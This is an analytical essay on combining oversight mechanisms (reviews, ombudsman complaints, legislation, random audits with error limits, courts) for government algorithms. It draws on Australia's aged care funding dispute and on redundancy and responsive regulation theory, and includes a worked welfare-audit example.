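| Proposal | Who could act | When | Could that person replace the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Senate's bill | A qualified assessor | Her clinical judgement says the result is wrong | Yes |
| The Ombudsman's recommendation | An assessment delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | Yes |
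| The government's escalation process | An assessor, in complex cases | The funding does not seem to match the person's needs | No, only the answers that go into the algorithm |

The escalation process may help when the assessor has missed something. But if the answers are accurate and the formula is at fault, the assessor can get a better result only by recording something untrue. Some assessors may be tempted to do so, and false answers would spoil the data the department needs to improve the algorithm. The Older Persons Advocacy Network welcomed the process as "a sensible approach", but wanted independent advocates to take part and asked for clearer routes of appeal.

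The government has also promised a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027. Its usefulness will depend on whether the reviewer can override the algorithm and how the government defines "exceptional". If a fault affects thousands of people in the same way, none of their cases may look exceptional.

### Which mechanism led to which

The order of events suggests how one mechanism led to another, though officials seldom say why they changed course.

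| What people did | What followed | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Families, assessors and advocacy groups complained | The Ombudsman opened an investigation | 5½ months |
| Campaigners publicised cases of motor neurone disease | The government created a priority pathway | 7 months |
| Senators passed the override bill | The minister promised human oversight | 8 months |
| The Ombudsman investigated the tool | The department published information about the algorithm | 11 months |
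| The Ombudsman finished the investigation | A public finding that the department had acted unreasonably | Almost 12 months |

The clearest link is between the bill and the minister's promise, which he made as the Senate was about to defeat the government. The investigation probably contributed to the algorithm's publication, since the department released the information only 20 days before the Ombudsman's report. That link is less certain because senators and campaigners had also been asking for the information.

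Individual reviews had changed more people's funding decisions than any other route, but only 132 by early June. They did not change the formula. Their main contribution to wider reform may have been to show a sharp rise in requests, which a senator or journalist could easily understand. The complaints similarly gave the Ombudsman a reason to look at the whole system.

The Ombudsman could find fault but had no power to order a remedy, and the Senate could not make a bill law on its own. Together they made the government promise more than it had offered in June. But both relied on other people for evidence, and neither established how often the algorithm was wrong.

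The government has announced an independent review of how the tool sets classes and priorities, and its report is due in the first half of 2027. By then, older people will have waited more than 18 months for an outside judgement on the algorithm itself. Some may die or move into residential care before any correction reaches them.

At the start of December 2026, assessors still could not replace a result for ongoing home care. The government had not committed to re-deciding all affected cases. Even under the Senate's bill, only people who asked would get a reassessment, so those who did not know the algorithm had placed them too low would miss out.

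## How to combine mechanisms at low, medium and high stakes

In Australia's aged care dispute, reviews, complaints, an investigation and a bill all put pressure on the health department, but each ran on its own timetable. A government can plan how to combine such mechanisms before it launches a system. It needs mechanisms that are unlikely to all miss the same fault, and a way for whoever finds a fault to get it fixed by someone with enough power to do so.

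### Why backups fail together

The argument for overlapping safeguards in government goes back to the political scientist Martin Landau. His article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) begins with an emergency landing in which the pilot used other parts of the plane to compensate for a rudder problem. Landau thought public administrators were wrong to treat overlap between offices as waste. His main argument, quoted in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, is that a system with enough backups can be more reliable than any of its parts, as the mathematician John von Neumann had shown, and that a few extra backups make failure much rarer.

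Overlap also makes mistakes visible. If only one office looks at a benefit claim, nobody has a second answer to compare with the first. Landau argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

Suppose a benefits model has a fault that affects thousands of people. Appeals have a 60% chance of revealing it within a year, complaints to an ombudsman have a 50% chance, and a legal charity's casework has a 40% chance. If the three are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the others more likely, the chance that all three miss the fault is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%, compared with 40% for appeals alone.

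But all three mechanisms depend on somebody suspecting the software. Suppose people can learn about the software only from the agency's standard letter, and there is a 30% chance that the letter doesn't mention it. If it doesn't, nobody knows to appeal, complain or call the charity. The earlier probabilities apply only when the letter mentions the software, so the chance that all three miss the fault is 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.12), or about 38%. That is barely better than appeals alone with a letter that always mentions the software.

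| Arrangement | Chance that everyone misses the fault for a year |
|---|---|
| Three independent mechanisms | 12% |
| The same three, all relying on a letter that fails 30% of the time | 38% |
| Those three plus a fourth that also needs the letter and would otherwise find the fault half the time | 34% |
| Those three plus a random audit that finds the fault half the time and needs no letter | 19% |
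| The original three with a better letter, which fails 10% of the time | 21% |

The fourth mechanism that needs the letter achieves very little, and a hundred more like it could not bring the figure below 30%. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, gives engineers at NASA the general rule that no number of backups can reduce the total risk below the risk of a failure they share. Shared failures typically make up only about a tenth of all failures, but they are usually the cause when a system with many backups breaks down completely.

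*When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) describes two such breakdowns. In 1982 all four engines of a Boeing 747 failed over the Indian Ocean because they had taken in ash from the same volcano. Any one engine could have kept the plane flying fairly safely, and engineers had thought it practically impossible for all four to fail. The engines restarted once the plane had dropped out of the ash cloud. In 1996 the guidance computer of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shut down after producing a number too large for it to handle. Its identical backup produced the same number and shut down too.

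Public bodies can share weaknesses in the same way. Australia's Ombudsman accepted the departments' view of the law on Robodebt, and for years the highest Dutch court accepted the tax office's harsh reading of the childcare rules. An auditor who checks a model's flags against the records that produced them tends to repeat the model's mistakes. Jones recommends building backups from different technologies and keeping them apart. For a government system, that means including at least one mechanism that doesn't depend on affected people noticing a problem, and giving overseers their own lawyers and sources of data.

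A backup can also stop working without anyone noticing. Downer recounts that in 1995 American aviation regulators criticised the Boeing 737's rudder controls because a reserve part did so little that it could break unnoticed. An appeal route that hardly anyone uses, or an emergency power that nobody has exercised, carries a similar risk. A government could test the whole route once a year by submitting invented cases with known mistakes and checking whether they reach someone who can order a correction.

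### From finding a fault to fixing it

Some mechanisms are useful together because each has something the other lacks. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* gives the example of voters, who can punish a government but may know little about what it does, and the press, which may be well informed but has no formal power to punish. Similarly, an auditor can find a faulty model and a council can end its use.

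This arrangement corrects a fault only if every step works, so one weak step can make it fail. If an auditor has an 80% chance of finding a fault, and the agency acts on half of such findings, the chance of a correction is 40%. A second, independent auditor who is equally good would raise the chance of finding the fault to 96%, but the chance of a correction only to 48%. During Robodebt, a body that could make the department stop would have helped more than another body that could criticise it.

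*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) recommends a pyramid of responses to companies that break the rules, so that a regulator can get its way without constantly using its harshest powers. The regulator starts with persuasion, then sends a warning letter. If that fails, it seeks a fine, then a prosecution, then a temporary suspension of the company's licence, and finally the permanent loss of the licence. Most cases end near the bottom of the pyramid because the company knows what comes next. Television stations know that a regulator whose only real power is to take them off the air can almost never use it.

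Oversight of government software often lacks intermediate measures. An ombudsman can recommend a change and a legislature can abolish a programme, but few bodies can quickly suspend a model for a month while someone checks it. A better sequence would be to question the agency, publish a finding with a deadline, suspend the system temporarily and, if necessary, shut it down. Fines make less sense because taxpayers would pay them.

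Starting gently helps inspectors learn about problems. Braithwaite often saw coal mine safety directors and nursing directors take an inspector aside to point out a danger that head office would not pay to fix. They told far more to inspectors who seemed friendly than to those who behaved like police. Staff who work with a faulty model every day may also be more open with an auditor who has not come to punish them.

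But an agency can exploit patience. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss research showing that a company may gain by holding out even when obeying the rules would cost it little, because it can postpone the expense and bargain for easier terms. Penalties that rise with time remove this incentive. One way to guarantee the increase is to make a penalty automatic, so that the company knows the regulator cannot back down. Ayres and Braithwaite put automatic punishment at the top of their pyramid of regulatory strategies because it is inflexible. The equivalent for a government model is an error limit, fixed before launch, that suspends the model as soon as an audit shows it has exceeded the limit.

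The evidence for the pyramid is suggestive. A study of 96 Australian regulators identified a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. This fits the theory, but Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the data could not show how well these regulators achieved their goals. Their theory also concerns companies, which cannot cut their regulator's budget or dismiss its head. A government sometimes can, which is one reason to involve outsiders. John Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, warns that money will corrupt regulation unless third parties take part. If claimants' groups receive the same audit figures as the overseer, they can go to court or the press when the overseer does nothing.

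The theory's presumption that the mildest response should come first also needs an exception. When a system is causing irreversible harm, the first response should be to suspend it. Someone who has lost the money she needs for food cannot wait while an overseer tries persuasion and then a warning.

### What each stakes level needs

Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, suggest having independent experts look for everything that could go wrong, then adding backups where a failure would be devastating. A Boeing 747 has three navigation systems for this reason, but it does not need backups for minor equipment such as a coffee machine. The table follows this approach, whichever method a government uses to grade its systems.

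Software that books appointments would usually be low-stakes. Software that calculates a small grant, which the agency can easily backdate, would be medium-stakes. A model that helps decide whose basic income stops would be high-stakes. Each level keeps the mechanisms of the levels below it. Entries in plain text are based on existing law or practice in at least one country, and *entries in italics* are proposed designs.

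| Stakes | Mechanism | Who can start it | Deadline | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Recheck by staff | The affected person | A month to ask; *ten working days to answer* | Reverse the result |
| Low | Complaint to an ombudsman | The affected person | *Three months to report* | Recommend a change |
| Low | *Count of the results that staff had to change* | *The agency* | *Every year* | *The manager must repair or end a system that passes a set limit* |
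| Medium | Appeal to an independent tribunal | The affected person | *Two months to decide* | Reverse the decision |
| Medium | *Duty to apply a lost ruling to everyone or appeal against it* | *The tribunal, if the fault affects other people* | *Two months* | *Reverse all affected decisions* |
| Medium | Data protection inquiry | Anyone with a complaint, or the authority itself | *Three months* | Suspend or end the use of personal data |
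| High | Advice from a community board, then a vote by an elected council | The agency must apply | Before launch, then every year | Refuse or end the system |
| High | Hearing before a payment stops | The affected person | Before the payment stops | Reverse the decision |
| High | *Random audit with an error limit* | *The auditor, without a complaint* | *Every three months* | *Suspend the system at once* |
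| High | Court challenge | An affected person or, in some countries, an organisation | *Two weeks to decide on an interim order* | Suspend the system or declare it unlawful |

The existing mechanisms come from several countries, and there is little evidence of how they would work together. The one-month limit for requesting a recheck comes from the British benefits system, and the hearing before a payment stops comes from American welfare law. The votes by elected councils come from American laws on police surveillance, so using them for welfare software would be new. Most of the deadlines are proposals, because the bodies concerned often have no deadlines of their own.

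Low-stakes systems get no outside audit or hearing, which keeps costs down. They still get the yearly count, because a system may do more harm than its grade suggests. If the count shows that people are losing money or care, the agency should have to regrade the system.

### A welfare model that flags 10,000 claims

Suppose a county welfare agency wants to use a model to flag people who may no longer qualify for a benefit worth $400 a month. It first takes the proposal to a community board that includes people who receive the benefit. The board cannot yet know how accurate the model will be, but it can say how many mistakes it would tolerate. The agency wants to keep the model running unless more than 30% of its flags are wrong, arguing that anyone can appeal. The board asks for a limit of 10%. The elected council chooses 20%, or at most one wrong flag for every four correct ones, and makes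 the limit a condition of approval.

In its first three months the model flags 10,000 claims, 3,000 of them wrongly. The agency writes to everyone whose claim was flagged. People who appeal within a month keep their benefit until a hearing, and the agency stops paying everyone else. When insurers refused Medicare patients a place in a nursing facility, 18% appealed, and 95% of those won. If people here appeal and win at the same rates, 540 of the 3,000 wrongly flagged people appeal and 513 win. The other 27 lose even though they qualify, and 2,460 never appeal. Together, these 2,487 people lose almost $1 million a month.

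An auditor now picks 400 of the 10,000 cases at random. She asks the people in those cases for evidence and gets wage records directly from their employers, so she does not rely on the model's data. She finds that 120 of the flags, or 30%, were wrong. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 400), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 25.5% and 34.5%. Even the lower figure is above the council's limit, so the agency has to suspend the model, which would have kept running under the limit the agency wanted.

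A sample of 400 can be enough even when the model flagged far more cases, because precision depends mainly on the size of the sample. A sample this size is also very unlikely to stop a good model by chance. If only 15% of the flags were wrong, the probability of a random sample this bad would be far below one in a thousand.

If the result is closer to the limit, the auditor needs to check more cases. Had she found 23% of the flags wrong, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 19% to 27%, which includes the limit of 20%. If she checked another 1,200 cases and the rate stayed at 23%, the range would shrink to between 21% and 25%. That is above the limit, so the model would be suspended. The rule should set out this step in advance. Otherwise the agency could dismiss bad results as uncertain, and its critics could demand a suspension over a sample that was bad by chance.

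The audit can also miss a fault that affects a small group. If 40 of the 400 people belong to one ethnic minority, the margin of error for that group is about 14 percentage points, too wide to show most differences in treatment. The auditor should therefore draw extra cases from groups that the model might treat unfairly. She also needs a separate sample of claims that the model did not flag, because the first sample cannot show whom the model overlooked.

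Suspending the model protects future claimants but doesn't return anyone's money. The agency now has to re-decide every flagged case not already corrected on appeal or checked by the audit, about 9,100 cases. The ombudsman can ask why the model went wrong, follow the re-deciding to the end and tell the public how many people are still waiting. If she finds that most of the mistakes came from out-of-date wage records, the agency could run a fresh payroll check, restore most of the wrongly stopped payments within weeks, and leave the harder cases to its staff. HMRC used a check like this to reinstate thousands of Child Benefit payments. If the agency gets every case right, it finds all 2,487 people, including the 27 who had lost their appeals. A second random sample would show whether the agency had decided the cases correctly.

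People may still have to wait for these reviews. Restoring everyone's payments immediately would help eligible people, but most of the money would go to people who do not qualify. A reasonable compromise is to resume paying anyone whose review the agency has not finished within 30 days. This limits the hardship and gives the agency a reason to hurry.

Claimants should be able to go to court from the start, not only as a last resort. If the agency ignores the limit, a claimants' group can ask for an interim order to enforce the suspension. The court can also settle questions that no audit can, such as whether the law allows the agency to stop someone's benefit just because they didn't reply to a letter. If the law doesn't allow this, some of the agency's decisions were unlawful even where the model was right about the claimant. A court also protects people whose interests the council may be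 willing to sacrifice because they have few votes.

Finally, the proposal goes back to the board and the council. The agency may have a better model by then, and the audit and the ombudsman's findings give the board far more information than it had at first. The board can ask whether the corrected model would be worth the worry it causes to thousands of eligible people. The council then decides whether to restart the model with new conditions or end it.

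In this example, appeals corrected 17% of the mistakes, and new decisions made after the audit corrected the rest. Appeals were still worth having because they let 513 people keep their money without interruption, while the others went without it for some time.

### The costs of layering

Critics expect overlapping oversight to be expensive and confusing, but Schillemans and Bovens (2011) considered its problems moderate at five Dutch public agencies. The agencies, which included the land registry and a large benefits agency, answered to both a ministry and a supervisory board. For *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, the researchers used documents and about 90 interviews to look for seven harms that other scholars had predicted, such as paralysis and constant fault-finding, and found traces of most of them. Fees for a board came to about €100,000 a year, less than a sixth of what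 the agency's top managers earned. Senior staff time was scarcer than money, and one official complained that the same documents came round three times.

These findings are good evidence that a large agency can cope with some overlap. They are weaker evidence that overlap corrects mistakes, because the boards were mostly friendly to the agencies and lost every recorded conflict with a ministry. *Redundant Accountability* (2010), a related study of nine Dutch agencies, concludes that overlap makes it more likely that someone will discover unwanted behaviour. Neither study was about automated decisions or about mechanisms that affected people can start themselves.

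Using fewer mechanisms, chosen because they differ, reduces the cost. Jones finds that adding more than two or three identical backups usually brings little benefit when they can fail together. Overseers can also ask for the same basic records in the same format, so that the agency prepares them only once, as long as the auditor still collects her own evidence. In the welfare example, an audit at $150 a case would cost $60,000, and checking the remaining files by hand would cost about $1.4 million. That is roughly what the 2,487 people lose in six weeks. But the agency pays for both the checks and the benefits, so its budget will show only costs. The audit should therefore have separate funding that the agency cannot cut.

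Delay is a more serious objection. *Dissecting multiple accountabilities* (Aleksovska and Schillemans, 2022) presented 270 Dutch regulators with imagined situations that varied the number of overseers and their demands. Both affected how likely the regulators were to ask for help or put work off, but conflicting demands mattered more than the number of overseers. It would therefore help to settle conflicts before launch, for example by having the council choose one error limit for every overseer to use. The mechanisms should also run at the same time, so that an auditor or court can examine the model before a claimant's appeal is finished. If one body misses its deadline, the case should move automatically to the next. Abiri similarly recommends that impartial reviews have published timelines and correct both the result and the rule behind it.

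Overlap can also let everyone blame someone else. After one policy failure, a Dutch ministry told parliament that a supervisory board should have done its work better. An official later admitted to Schillemans and Bovens that this was untrue. To prevent this, the government should name, before launch, one senior official who must correct any fault, whoever finds it. The overseers would answer only for their own checks. Putting one person in charge carries a risk that Downer describes in engineering, where the device that switches between backups can break and make them useless. The auditor should therefore be able to suspend the model without that official's consent.

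Each body may also do less because it assumes another is watching. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that this can make a system with more backups less reliable. Suppose an auditor working alone would find a fault with probability 0.6. If three bodies share the task and each relaxes until its own chance is only 0.2, the chance that at least one finds the fault is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, compared with 60% for the single auditor. The best remedy is to give each body a different job and make it publish what it did and did not check. A statement like this from HMRC's review board would have shown that somebody else needed to examine how HMRC used the travel matches.

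Extra safeguards may also encourage an agency to take more risks. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear plants could increase the danger. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that such arguments show a need for careful planning but do not prove that extra guards bring no benefit. That seems right for government software too. An agency might launch a poorly tested model because it expects appeals and audits to catch the mistakes. It will be less tempted if it has to pay for re-deciding the cases from its own budget and cannot restart the model until errors in a new random sample are below the limit.
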